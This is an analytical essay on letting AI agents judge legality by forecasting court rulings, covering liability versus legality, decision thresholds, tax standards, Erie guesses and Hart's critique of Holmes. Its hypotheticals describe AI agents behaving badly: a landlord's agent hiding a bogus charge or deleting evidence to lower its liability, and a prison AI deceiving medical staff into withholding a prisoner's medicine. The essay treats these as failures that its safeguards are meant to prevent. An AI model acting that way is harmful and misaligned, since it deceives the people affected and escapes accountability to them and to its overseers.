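A model with little predictive power would produce much the same pattern. If it couldn't distinguish one appeal from another, its best forecast for each would be close to the Court's usual reversal rate, so the forecasts would bunch together even if the lawyers knew who was going to win. The model got most of the unanimous affirmances wrong, which suggests that some of the apparent closeness came from its inability to distinguish between cases. Stiglitz proposes a better test, which would compare forecasts for Supreme Court cases with forecasts for appeals that went no further. He has not run it, and he warns that one term is too small a sample to settle the question.

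### What the training data leave out

If courts mostly see close cases, everyday conduct should be easier to judge than the cases used to test prediction. Stiglitz thinks the Supreme Court's cases are probably the least predictable in the legal system. Most of what an agent does for a business, such as paying an invoice or booking a meeting room, would not make a lawyer hesitate.

A predictor trained on court decisions has seen few examples of ordinary, undisputed conduct, because no court has needed to rule, for example, that a company may pay its invoices on time. A general-purpose language model has read about ordinary business in other sources and would probably recognize it as lawful, but a test on decided cases doesn't measure that ability.

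The difference between decided cases and everyday actions matters because nearly all everyday actions are lawful. Suppose a predictor correctly identifies 80% of unlawful actions and 80% of lawful ones. In a set of court cases where half the defendants broke the law, 80% of its "unlawful" answers would be right. Now suppose an agent uses it to check 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unlawful. If its accuracy stays the same, it will flag 80 of the unlawful actions and 1,980 lawful ones. About 96% of its warnings would be false alarms, and it would classify the other 20 unlawful actions as lawful.

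Adding ordinary conduct to the training data might help, but somebody would have to label it. Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where earlier human decisions determine which outcomes people can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court if released.

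Whether a legal claim has a court outcome depends on whether the victim notices the harm and sues. If a customer overlooks a small overcharge, there is no court record of it. A developer who treats every transaction without a lawsuit as lawful would then use the overcharge as an example of lawful conduct. The predictor would make its worst mistakes on violations that victims rarely discover.

### Two questions about the same action

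An agent could ask a predictor the liability question, "Will I be held liable?", or the legality question, "Would a court that knew all the facts hold this unlawful?" The two questions can have very different answers.

Suppose a landlord's AI agent plans to deduct $40 from a tenant's deposit for cleaning that nobody did. There is a 10% chance that the tenant will notice, a 20% chance that a tenant who notices will sue, and a 90% chance that the landlord will lose if sued. The probability of liability is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.018, or 1.8%. If a court that knew all the facts would also have a 90% chance of ruling against the landlord, the probability that the deduction is illegal under this test is 90%.

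The agent could lower the probability of liability in two ways. It could hide the charge in a line called "move-out costs", so that only 1% of tenants notice. Or it could charge only for cleaning that someone has actually done, which might lower the chance of losing a lawsuit to 9%.

| Plan | Tenant notices | Tenant then sues | Landlord then loses | Liability | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
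| Charge for cleaning nobody did | 10% | 20% | 90% | 1.8% | 90% |
| Hide the same charge | 1% | 20% | 90% | 0.18% | 90% |
| Charge only for real cleaning | 10% | 20% | 9% | 0.18% | 9% |

Hiding the charge satisfies the liability question just as well as making it honest, and hiding it is cheaper. The agent could also charge only tenants who are moving abroad, because they are less likely to sue. Neither tactic changes the answer to the legality question. US tax rules similarly tell advisers to ignore the chance that nobody will audit a return.

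O'Keefe and colleagues describe a case where the probability of liability could be close to zero. An AI system running a state prison deceives the medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, and he permanently loses some of his eyesight. He could have sued a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, but that statute applies only to a "person", and the AI system is not one. The staff did not know they were withholding medicine he needed, and in this example the state is immune. The prisoner therefore has nobody to sue, even though the Constitution forbids deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs.

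Predicting a court's ruling is a sound test of legality only if the predictor receives the true facts. If the landlord's agent deletes the cleaning schedule, the tenant may be unable to prove that nobody cleaned, and a real court might rule for the landlord. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent should ignore its ability to hide evidence illegally when it forecasts a ruling, because that ability doesn't affect whether the conduct is lawful.

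Court records are also poorly labeled for judging whether conduct is legal. Lera and colleagues count a dismissal on procedural grounds as a loss for the plaintiff, which makes sense for forecasting lawsuits. But a predictor trained on such labels could treat a landlord's conduct as lawful because a tenant sued too late. *ClassActionPrediction* (2022), a dataset of US class actions, labels settlements, about 49% of its cases, as wins for the plaintiffs. Some companies settle weak claims because a trial would cost more, so a predictor trained on these labels could treat lawful conduct as unlawful.

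Developers could instead ask experts to judge the underlying facts, as Studdert and Mello did with malpractice claims. The predictor would then predict the experts' judgments rather than a court's. The experts would also need files on conduct that nobody had complained about, which the malpractice study did not have.

### Rules that no court is likely to review

Some rules bind the government but almost never come before a judge. O'Keefe and colleagues call this perhaps the most important practical limitation of having agents predict rulings. It is serious for their proposal because government is where they most want AI agents to follow the law.

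The War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, generally requires a president to withdraw US forces from hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorizes them to stay. In 2011 members of Congress sued over an air campaign in Libya that had passed the 60-day limit. A federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the campaign was lawful, because the members lacked standing (the legal right to sue).

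Suppose an AI agent at the Pentagon has to prepare orders for day 61 of a similar campaign. A predictor might correctly forecast that a court would dismiss any lawsuit, but that wouldn't make the orders lawful. The agent could ask how a court would rule if it had to decide whether they were lawful, but the predictor would have almost no rulings on the 60-day limit to learn from.

Within the executive branch, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually answers such questions, using authority delegated by the president. If an agent relied on predictions of what that office would say, lawyers who work for the president would decide what the agent may do for the president, which would weaken the protection against abuse of power that O'Keefe and colleagues want. If the agent instead rejected the office's interpretation, it might intrude on the president's authority to interpret the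 law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues list this conflict among their open research questions.

### Conduct without precedent

New kinds of conduct raise a different problem, because courts could rule on them but have not yet done so. Lera and colleagues' model relies most on the outcomes of similar earlier cases. For each document, it finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that courts have resolved. This search always returns cases, even if none in the database is really similar. Their model also receives a measure of how close the matches are, but an agent that receives only "lawful, 85%" from a language model gets no warning when similar cases are lacking.

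Suppose two companies' agents negotiate a contract, and one company later says its agent had no authority to agree to it. A court could compare the agent to an employee who exceeded his instructions, and the company might escape the contract. It could also compare the agent to an automatic ordering system, whose orders the company would normally have to honor. Both comparisons have many precedents, so the forecast depends on which one the court chooses. In the Perplexity dispute, the trial judge applied a precedent about an outside company's access, while the appeal judges treated the assistant as the user's own tool.

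Nobody can check a predictor's calibration on this kind of conduct until courts have decided a number of cases involving it. Good calibration on employment or tax disputes is weak evidence that the predictor will be well calibrated here.

### Knowledge and intent

Many laws apply only if the defendant had a certain state of mind. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of making a false written statement to obtain property, which is a crime only if the person knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Suppose an AI sales agent writes that a machine has passed a safety test, but page 212 of a 300-page manual in the agent's input reports that the machine failed.

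Judges and juries usually work out what people knew from their words, their actions and the circumstances. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to do the same for an AI agent:

- treat anything in its input as something it knew
- examine the reasoning it wrote down before acting
- study its internal workings
- weigh all the available evidence together, as some scholars propose for corporations

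If the court treats the sales agent as knowing everything in its input, it will find that the agent knew about the failed test. A human employee with the same manual might only have been careless. A predictor trained on rulings about human defendants can't learn which approach courts will take to AI agents.

It might also forecast that a court would find software incapable of knowing or intending anything. That could well be correct, since the Ninth Circuit has held that "whoever" in the hacking statute means a person. But an agent that relied on this forecast would be free to commit any offense that requires knowledge or intent.

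One solution O'Keefe and colleagues consider is to ignore the mental state and look only at the act. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain property can't commit this offense, whatever it knows. Another is to ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

Judging legality by the act alone works less well when intent makes an ordinary act unlawful. Carrying a crowbar is usually legal unless the person plans to break into a building with it. An agent that ignored intent would have to refuse every order for a crowbar or accept them all, including one from a user who has just described a planned burglary.

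## Turning a probability into permission or refusal

Suppose a predictor gives a 12% chance that a court would find an action unlawful. That figure alone doesn't determine whether the agent should go ahead. The estimate might also be 40% for a different court, or rise to 40% after the next appeal. The designers therefore have to specify the court, place and date of the imagined ruling, as well as the level of risk at which the agent stops.

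### Which court, where and when

A trial court's likely ruling is an unreliable guide for an agent. Someone planning a lawsuit would naturally start with it, because a trial court would hear the case first and most cases go no further. But a single judge usually decides, and in the Perplexity dispute the trial judge's interpretation lasted only five months. If every agent followed the latest trial court ruling, one judge could change the behavior of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that this would magnify one judge's mistakes or unusual legal philosophy even if all judges acted in good faith. They suggest that disputes about the law governing such agents should start before a panel of trial judges drawn at random from around the country.

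An appeal court's rulings bind the trial courts below it, and several judges decide each case. The highest court's rulings are final, but it hears so few cases that a forecast of its ruling is usually about a case it will never hear.

Forecasts for different levels of court can also conflict. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, US courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* (Bradley and Grove, 2025) describes how the Supreme Court spent about a decade deciding cases on agency interpretations, often without citing *Chevron*, before it overruled the doctrine in June 2024. In 2023, a company's agent might have had to decide whether to obey an agency rule that stretched the wording of a statute. A lower court would probably have upheld the rule, because *Chevron* still bound lower courts, while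 the Supreme Court might well have struck it down. Whether the agent complied would have depended on which court its designers had chosen for it to predict.

The choice of jurisdiction raises a different problem, because a user or developer who could choose freely would pick the most lenient law. Kolt and colleagues ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to decide which jurisdiction applies. Shaull (2020), in *An Erie Silence*, recounts how a Kentucky taxi company got around its state's law in the 1920s. The company wanted to enforce a monopoly on soliciting passengers at a railroad station, but Kentucky's highest court had held such monopoly agreements illegal. The company therefore dissolved, re-formed in Tennessee and sued in federal court, where judges could apply their own view of the common law. It won in the US Supreme Court in 1928. An AI agent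 could move its work to a server in another country much more easily. A cautious designer could have the agent get a forecast for every jurisdiction whose law plausibly applies and act on the least favorable, although the strictest country would then set the rule for everyone whose business involves that country.

A legality test should use the law in force when the agent acts, whereas a litigant wants to know how a court will rule when the case gets there, perhaps three years later. The predictor still needs frequent updates. One whose information ended in July 2026 would have missed the Ninth Circuit's decision on Perplexity in August. Following the law in force at the time also doesn't guarantee that the agent will win a later case, because US courts usually apply a new interpretation to past conduct in civil cases.

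### The expected-cost rule

Once the forecast refers to a definite court and date, the agent needs a threshold for refusing, which it can set with a simple rule from decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that the action is unlawful, *U* the loss from carrying out an unlawful action, and *R* the loss from refusing a lawful one. Going ahead has an expected loss of *p* × *U*, and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *R*. The two are equal when *p* = *R* ÷ (*R* + *U*), so the agent should refuse whenever *p* is higher than that.

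The threshold depends only on how bad an unlawful action is compared with a needless refusal. The retailer's agent in the opening example had a threshold of 20%, which makes sense if an unlawful action is four times as bad.

| How many times worse an unlawful action is than a needless refusal | Threshold | Expected unlawful acts if 10,000 actions each carry exactly that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5,000 |
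| 4 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 19 | 5% | 500 |
| 99 | 1% | 100 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 1 |

The cost of an unlawful action has to include the harm to its victims and to the public. If it covered only the principal's fines and legal fees, an agent following the rule would act like Holmes's bad man. Even with all the harm included, the threshold for refusing still rises with the profit at stake. If refusing would cost a company $1 million and the unlawful act would do $1 million of harm, the threshold is 50%. Designers can prevent profit from raising the threshold by fixing the ratio of the two costs in advance for each kind of wrong, so that the agent can't recalculate it for a lucrative plan.

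Fixed ratios also account for the difference between serious and minor wrongs. O'Keefe and colleagues consider it much more important that agents not murder, and that agents acting for the state follow the Constitution, than that agents not jaywalk. They doubt that an agent should avoid every action it predicts may be unlawful, partly because it is hard to foresee how a law will apply and partly because legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. A delivery agent might reasonably accept a 20% risk of breaking a parking rule, but it would be absurd for it to accept a 20% risk of unlawfully causing someone's death.

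Very low thresholds are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of an agent's cleared actions are unlawful, a tester would need to check about 300 of them without finding a violation. For a limit of 0.01%, the tester would need to check about 30,000. Stiglitz had 56 cases in his test term, and the probabilities for them were off by an average of nine percentage points. For the most serious wrongs, a prohibition that no forecast can override is probably safer than a very low threshold. Kolt and colleagues list a similar choice for designers, between probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees of compliance.

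### Small risks add up

A risk that can sound acceptable for one decision adds up over many. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with a calibrated 5% risk of being unlawful, will commit about 500 unlawful acts, all of which the test permitted. If the actions raise unrelated legal questions, the agent will more likely than not have broken the law at least once after 14 actions.

If all 10,000 actions raise the same legal question, the average is still 500 unlawful actions, but the risk is very different. Suppose an agent adds the same doubtful fee to 10,000 bills. There is a 95% chance that every bill is lawful and a 5% chance that every bill is unlawful. A company run by people might discover its mistake after a few dozen complaints, but the agent could send all the bills in an afternoon.

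Most of an agent's actions would carry far less risk than the threshold allows. If the average risk were 0.1%, the expected number of unlawful acts would be ten. The threshold doesn't control that average, so an agent could pass every test while its actions became riskier on average. A developer could also limit the agent's total risk by adding up the predicted risks of everything it does and stopping it when the total reaches, say, five expected violations.

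Risks also add up within a single action. Ten independent claims with a 4% chance of success each would all fall below a 5% threshold, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 34%. The threshold should therefore apply to the action as a whole.

### When to ask a human

The agent can also ask a human, but that costs money too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that refusing a lawful order costs $100, carrying out an unlawful one does $1,900 of harm, and asking a lawyer costs $20. Without the lawyer, the agent should refuse if the risk that the order is unlawful is above 5%. With the lawyer, it should go ahead only if the expected harm is below $20, which means a risk of about 1% or less, and refuse outright only if the expected loss from refusing is below $20, which means a risk of at least 80%. Between 1% and 80%, it should ask.

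That range is wide because asking the lawyer costs much less than making a mistake. Its width also depends on the lawyer always being right. A lawyer who gets 200 questions a day may start approving them without reading, and then the $20 buys very little protection against mistakes.

The agent should also ask when the predictor has found few or no similar rulings, even if the risk appears low.

### What tax advisers do with probabilities

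US tax law has tied consequences to predicted rulings for decades. Taxpayers file returns long before any court considers them, and many questions have no certain answer. If a position taken on a return fails and the tax shortfall is large enough, the usual penalty is 20% of the unpaid amount, on top of the tax and interest. Whether the penalty applies depends partly on how strong the position was.

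| Standard | Chance that the position would succeed | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Above 50% | A preparer's advice on a tax shelter |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | An ordinary position that the return does not flag |
| Reasonable basis | About 20% | A position that the taxpayer discloses on the return |

The first percentage comes from the Treasury's regulations, and the other two are practitioners' rules of thumb. The regulations define substantial authority by comparing the weight of the legal authorities on each side, and they treat a merely arguable position as lacking a reasonable basis.

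These thresholds would be far too generous for most of what an agent does. Substantial authority lets a taxpayer claim a deduction that has a 60% chance of failing. Under the expected-cost rule, that makes sense only if giving up a valid deduction is one and a half times as bad as claiming an invalid one. But the standards determine who pays a penalty, and a taxpayer whose position fails still owes the tax, which the government can recover with interest. Other harms, such as a prisoner's loss of eyesight, can't be reversed.

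The tax rule on disclosure is worth copying for AI agents. Taxpayers can take a weaker position if they disclose it on the return, because the tax authority can then object. Similarly, if a landlord's agent is unsure whether it may deduct a cleaning charge from a deposit, it could describe the charge plainly to the tenant and explain how to dispute it. In exchange, the agent could be allowed to proceed at a somewhat higher predicted probability that a court would rule the deduction illegal.

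The regulations also settle several choices that the designer of a compliance oracle has to make. Besides excluding the chance of escaping an audit, they fix the date on which a position needs substantial authority as either the day the taxpayer files the return or the last day of the tax year. A favorable precedent from the appeal court that would hear the taxpayer's case is enough, even if courts elsewhere disagree. The regulations also list what counts as authority, which includes statutes, regulations and court decisions but not textbooks or the opinions of tax professionals. A tax adviser therefore can't strengthen a position by citing another adviser's confidence, or presumably by citing a predictor's estimate.

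Accountants have a stricter version. Under ASC 740, the US accounting standard for income taxes, a company can count the benefit of an uncertain tax position in its financial statements only if the position would more likely than not be upheld on its technical merits, including in any appeals. The company must presume that the tax authority will examine the position with full knowledge of all relevant information. This is very close to asking whether a court that knew all the facts would find the conduct unlawful. Thousands of companies have to answer the tax question every year, so the legality question is workable too, at least where the facts are mostly in the company's own records and an auditor checks the answer.

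### Erie guesses

An Erie guess is a federal judge's estimate of how a state's highest court would rule on an unsettled question. The name comes from *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), which required federal courts to apply state law in disputes between citizens of different states and so ended the taxi company's maneuver.

Federal judges try to predict how the state's highest court would rule because that court has the final word on state law. Decisions of the state's lower courts count as evidence, but the federal judge can depart from them. *Predicated Predictions* (Clerkin, 2021) traces the method to U.S. Supreme Court decisions that directed judges to use "all the available data". This includes related rulings, passing remarks in the state court's opinions, new statutes, legal scholarship and trends in other states. In a Minnesota case that Shaull describes, a couple who had collided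 with an overturned truck accused the transport company of choosing its driver carelessly. Minnesota had never recognized such a claim against a company that hires an independent contractor. The federal judge looked at how the state's supreme court had treated similar claims, predicted that it would accept this one, and let the case continue.

Two studies have checked such guesses against what the state courts did later. Shaull took 100 of them from federal courts in the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven midwestern and southern states. The states' highest courts approved 23, rejected five and never cited the other 72. Clerkin collected 97 bolder guesses, in which a federal judge predicted that a state's highest court would abandon one of its own precedents. State courts later confirmed 46 and rejected 21, while 30 remain untested.

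State courts rejected 18% of the guesses they addressed in the first study and 31% in the second. The second figure is for unusually hard questions, and neither study shows how state courts would have ruled on the guesses they never addressed. Shaull regards their silence as acquiescence, but it could mean that no suitable case came along. Even so, experienced judges made these errors after hearing both sides argue the point, which an agent deciding whether to act has not done.

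Feedback is also slow, since state courts in Clerkin's collection took about eight years on average to confirm or reject a guess, and by then the reasons may have changed. In 1973, a federal judge in Ohio predicted that an injured person's own carelessness would no longer defeat certain claims over railroad crossings. An appeals court rejected the prediction, and ten years later Ohio's supreme court dropped the old rule for all accident cases, after the legislature had stepped in. Nobody can say whether the prediction was right when the judge made it. The developer of a compliance oracle would have the same difficulty scoring forecasts about new kinds of conduct.

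Clerkin also compared the arguments that judges relied on. The most common was that nearly every other state had changed its rule. State courts confirmed 49% of the guesses that used this argument, counting untested guesses as failures. The figure was 57% when the precedent was very old, 56% when a related statute had changed, and 45% when judges combined the trend in other states with an argument that the new rule was better policy. Clerkin warns that the numbers of cases are small, but there is no sign in these results that a judge's own view of good policy helps to predict another court's ruling.

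Mistaken predictions can harm people. In *DeWeerth v. Baldinger*, the owner of a stolen painting lost in federal court because the judges predicted that New York would require owners to search diligently for their property. New York's highest court later rejected that requirement, but the federal court refused to reopen the case because the judgment was final. Errors can also spread to later cases. In 2009 the federal appeal court for Pennsylvania predicted that the state would adopt a newer set of rules on defective products, and it kept applying them until the state's supreme court expressly declined to adopt them in 2014. A predictor that thousands of agents consult could spread a mistake much further in five years.

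Abramowicz (2006), in *Predictive Decisionmaking*, notes that a judge who makes a bad Erie guess loses at most some reputation, whereas car insurers lose money when they misjudge a driver. He imagines a state that licenses young drivers only if an insurer will cover them at a low price. By analogy, a developer could make the supplier of a predictor pay when the predictor wrongly clears an action. But an insurer pays only when somebody sues, so it would care about the chance of liability rather than whether the conduct was lawful. The supplier would therefore also need to pay for violations that an independent audit finds.

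Some lawyers want federal judges to stop guessing how a state's highest court would rule. In 2025 the Washington Legal Foundation asked the Supreme Court to review two Ninth Circuit rulings, arguing that judges must apply state law as the state's highest court has declared it (*WLF Urges Supreme Court to Rein in Federal Courts’ “Erie Guessing”*, 2025). Glassman, in *Making State Law in Federal Court*, thinks judges should instead use their independent judgment when state precedents give no clear answer.

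A federal court can also avoid guessing through certification, in which it sends the question to the state's highest court and waits for the answer. By 2020 every state except North Carolina had some version of this procedure, though seven of the ten largest did not accept questions from federal trial courts. Normally the question must be one that could decide the case and that no precedent settles. Some federal courts in the Eighth Circuit also consider how often the issue is likely to come up again, how busy both courts are and whether the delay would hurt the parties. These would be good criteria for deciding when an agent should stop and ask. A long wait makes sense for a question that will recur in thousands of transactions but not for a one-off question about a small invoice.

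### Following a precedent that may fall

A lower federal court applying federal law works under nearly the opposite rule. It must follow a Supreme Court precedent that directly controls the case, even if the precedent's reasoning looks outdated. In 1985 the Supreme Court barred New York City from sending public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons. By the 1990s later decisions had undermined that ruling, and the city asked a trial court to lift the ban. The trial court refused. In *Agostini v. Felton* (1997) the Supreme Court overruled its 1985 decision but said the trial court had been right to refuse, because lower courts must leave the Supreme Court "the prerogative of overruling its own decisions". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote of the old precedent, "Good or bad, it was in fact the law," and agreed with the majority on this point, although she dissented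 from the decision to overrule it.

A good forecaster in 1996 might have put the chance that the precedent would be overruled at 80%, but a trial judge still had to apply it. Lower courts mostly behave this way. Bradley and Grove examined how federal appeal courts treated three doctrines that the Supreme Court had weakened without overruling, including *Chevron*, and found that judges rarely tried to predict what the current justices would do. *State Court Structure and Precedent* (Curtis, 2023), a survey of all fifty states, reports that 48 also require lower courts to follow higher-court precedent, while Kansas allows its intermediate appeal court to overrule a state supreme court precedent in anticipation of the supreme court doing so.

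Legal scholars disagree about whether judges should predict more. In *Precedent and Prediction* (1994), Evan Caminker argued that lower courts should predict how the court above them would rule on appeal, rather than decide for themselves what the law ought to be. When a trial judge can see that a ruling won't survive, following the prediction spares the parties an appeal and perhaps years of delay.

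Michael Dorf objected to such predictions in *Prediction and the Rule of Law* (1995), particularly when judges count the votes of individual justices. He feared that people would come to see the law as just the preferences of the current justices. One of Clerkin's cases shows both how well the method can work and why Dorf objected to it. In 1976 a federal trial judge in Iowa refused to apply a state statute because the justices who had called it unconstitutional or unwise now formed a majority of the state's supreme court. An appeal court disagreed and applied the statute. Four years later the state supreme court struck it down. The trial judge had predicted the ruling correctly, but the losing side could fairly complain that the statute was still in force and that only the court's membership had changed.

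Stiglitz's model learns how each justice tends to vote, so it makes the kind of forecast that Dorf criticized. A designer who shares Dorf's concern could limit what the oracle considers. Bradley and Grove propose such a limit for human judges. They would let lower courts consider criticism and narrowing of a precedent only when it appears in the Supreme Court's binding decisions. Dissents, concurring opinions, the Court's failure to cite a precedent and changes in neighboring areas of law would not count. An oracle built this way would be worse at forecasting the Supreme Court, but its answers would be closer to what the law requires of everyone until the Court rules.

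The same reasoning can protect people who act on a precedent. In *United States v. Mason* (1973), the federal government was a trustee for members of the Osage people and had paid Oklahoma's estate tax on their property, relying on a 1948 decision that upheld the tax. A lower court held that later rulings had weakened this decision so much that the government should have resisted the tax. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the trustee could rely on a precedent that the Court had neither overruled nor questioned.

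An agent could follow each precedent until it is overturned. If a precedent clearly permits an action, the agent may go ahead, though it should warn its user if the precedent looks likely to be overturned. If a precedent forbids the action, the agent should refuse, even if it predicts that the Supreme Court will soon change its mind. People sometimes break a law to challenge it in court, but that decision should be made by a person who is willing to face the consequences.

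Prediction still has a place in temporary decisions. *The Foreshadow Docket*, a book review in the *Columbia Law Review*, observes that a lower court does seem to need to guess the future law when it rules on a temporary stay or injunction, because it is deciding what should happen until the final ruling. An agent could likewise give forecasts more weight when it can undo the action. If a pending decision could make a shipment unlawful, the agent might delay the shipment for two days, even though it would have no grounds to cancel the order.

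A post on The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that a lower-court judge might have one duty to get the law right and another to avoid wasting the parties' time and money on a ruling that a higher court will probably reverse. An agent could similarly combine judgment with prediction by reasoning about the law first and then using the predictor as a check. It would go ahead if its own reading permits the action and the predictor gives a low risk, and ask first if its reading and the prediction disagree. This would catch some errors that either method alone would miss, but fewer if the same language model supplies both answers.

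### Asking the authority itself

An agent can't formally refer a legal question to a court. US federal courts don't answer hypothetical questions, although someone in a real dispute can ask for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on the parties' rights that can come before anyone has broken the law. Government agencies are often more flexible. Many tax authorities issue advance rulings, which tell a taxpayer how they will treat a planned transaction. The US version, the private letter ruling, generally binds the Internal Revenue Service toward the taxpayer who requested it if the request described the facts accurately, but other taxpayers can't use it as precedent. Most requests cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months, and the agency publishes a list of questions it won't answer.

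The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, can tell a company in a no-action letter that they would not recommend enforcement if it does what it has described. The letter doesn't bind the courts, and private investors can still sue. An agent that holds one has good evidence of what the staff will do, but still needs to judge whether the conduct is lawful.

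Neither procedure suits an agent that faces a new question every few minutes. Either could suit a company that plans to have its agents carry out the same kind of transaction 10,000 times, where asking costs little compared with being wrong every time. The protection lasts only as long as the facts stay the same, so the agent would have to compare each new transaction with the description in the original request.

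## Whether a predicted ruling is the same thing as the law

*The Concept of Law* (1961), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, contains the best-known criticism of Holmes's prediction theory. The difference between what officials will do and what the law requires is central to the book. An agent might have good reason to rely on forecasts of rulings even if the theory is false, but Hart's arguments help identify the cases in which those forecasts would mislead it.

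### Hart's objections

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit. If the law were only a prediction of her ruling, she would have to find out what the law is by forecasting her own decision, and any decision she made would prove the forecast right. In practice, she reads the lease and the statute and asks what they require. A trial judge could try to predict the appeal court's ruling instead, but the judges of the highest court have no higher court to predict.

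In the book's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart concludes that the theory can at best describe what private individuals and their advisers say about the law. When judges state a rule, they either treat it as a standard for deciding correctly or, as some extreme legal realists claimed, use it to hide a free choice.

Hart also points out that courts depend on rules. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, an earlier chapter, he separates rules that impose duties from rules that confer powers, such as the power to decide lawsuits. People who understood decisions and predictions but had no concept of a rule couldn't tell a judge's decision from anyone else's. So the rules that create courts, at least, must be more than predictions of what courts will do. Hart accepts that this doesn't refute a more modest theory that treats only private individuals' rights and duties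 as predictions.

Hart answers the modest theory by describing how people use legal rules. A driver who stops at a red light usually isn't estimating the chance of a fine. She criticizes other drivers who ignore the light, and she admits she was wrong if she ignores it herself. Hart calls this attitude the internal point of view. An observer who took only the external point of view could record how often drivers stop and how often the police fine those who don't, but would miss that drivers accept the rule.

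In response to Holmes, who had asked how the law looks to a bad man, Hart asked why lawyers shouldn't care just as much about the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what that is. A law-following agent is in the same position, so a forecast of a court's ruling helps it only as evidence of what the law requires.

### Final rulings can be wrong

Hart argues that the highest court can be wrong about the law even though no other court can overrule it. He compares the court to an official scorer in a game such as cricket. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. If they appoint a scorer and make his rulings final, they settle disputes faster but have to live with his mistakes. If he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but it is still a mistake because his job was to apply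 the scoring rule, which hasn't changed. A player who states the score is applying the same rule without the scorer's authority, rather than predicting what the scorer will write down.

Hart contrasts ordinary games such as cricket with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. The scorer in that game can't be wrong, and players can only predict his rulings. Hart admits that cricket would turn into this game if players accepted enough wrong rulings, and that a legal system could change in the same way. But he denies that giving officials the final word is enough to cause this change. Judges take office under rules they didn't make, and those rules are clear enough in central cases to make some rulings right and others wrong.

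A perfect predictor would forecast the drunk scorer's mistakes as well as his correct rulings. An agent that relied on these forecasts would claim a run whenever it expected the scorer to record one, whether or not the batsman had moved.

Near-perfect forecasts may become possible in some private disputes. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, reports that the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for deciding such disputes. An agent that could run the same model in advance would have a very good idea of the result.

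In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new nation with an AI judge, Judge.AI, that is much more predictable than any existing legal system. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the wording of the law, would have to welcome it, because predictability is the only value their theory rests on. But if people could consult Judge.AI before acting and it misread a statute, their forecasts would match its rulings perfectly while both were wrong about the law.

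### What Holmes got right

Holmes was speaking to lawyers about their work, and a client who asks what the law is usually wants to know what will happen to her. Pomona College's *Legal Realism* (2019), a set of course notes, presents the realists' theory as the claim that "What is the law?" is best understood as a request for a prediction. In support of this theory, the realist Jerome Frank used the example of a taxi company's lawsuit to suggest that the law is undetermined until the judges rule.

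If Holmes was only describing how to advise clients, Hart's point about judges doesn't apply to him. But Holmes said that the prophecies were what he meant by "the law", so this defense has to discount some of his own words. Holmes's bad man is also less lawless than the name suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the philosopher David Luban, who distinguishes the bad man from a "very bad man" who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and obstructs the people trying to collect. On that reading, an AI henchman is closer to the very bad man.

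Hart agreed with Holmes about unclear cases. He thought every rule has a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, which he called open texture. In one insurance case, a federal appeals judge had to consider whether installing a ground-level trampoline counted as "landscaping". Planting a hedge clearly counts and painting a kitchen clearly doesn't, but the word alone doesn't settle whether the trampoline does. In such cases, Hart wrote, the most a lawyer can usefully offer is often "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do".

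That is compatible with O'Keefe and his co-authors' position that prediction can be a sound way to act under uncertainty even if it is a false theory of law. A barometer can help forecast rain even though rain does not consist of barometer readings. But it works only because air pressure and rain are connected, and forecasts of rulings need a similar connection to the law.

Hart explains that we can predict a chess player will move a bishop diagonally because we know that chess players accept the rule. In the same way, most forecasts of rulings succeed because judges regard legal rules as standards they must follow. A forecast is therefore good evidence of the law only when it rests on judges applying the law, rather than on anything else that influences them.

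### When judges depart from the rule

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) separated the influence of precedent from that of sympathy for the defendant. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed to test human judges, set in a war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal came in four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

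GPT-4o's rulings followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students' rulings had on the same test. The 31 US federal judges who had taken it were swayed by sympathy for the defendant rather than by precedent.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to their *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they edited, GPT-4o still followed precedent and described any sympathetic facts it mentioned as legally irrelevant.

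GPT-4o was supposed to forecast the judges' ruling but gave its own reading of the law. A compliance oracle built by asking a general-purpose model what a court would do risks the same error. An agent that relied on such forecasts would adopt the model's method of interpretation, so its designers would still be choosing a method. Training a model on actual votes, as Stiglitz does, ties its answers more closely to what judges do. Newer models may also be better at taking a judge's perspective, since those that Zheng and colleagues tested made some use of a justice's profile.

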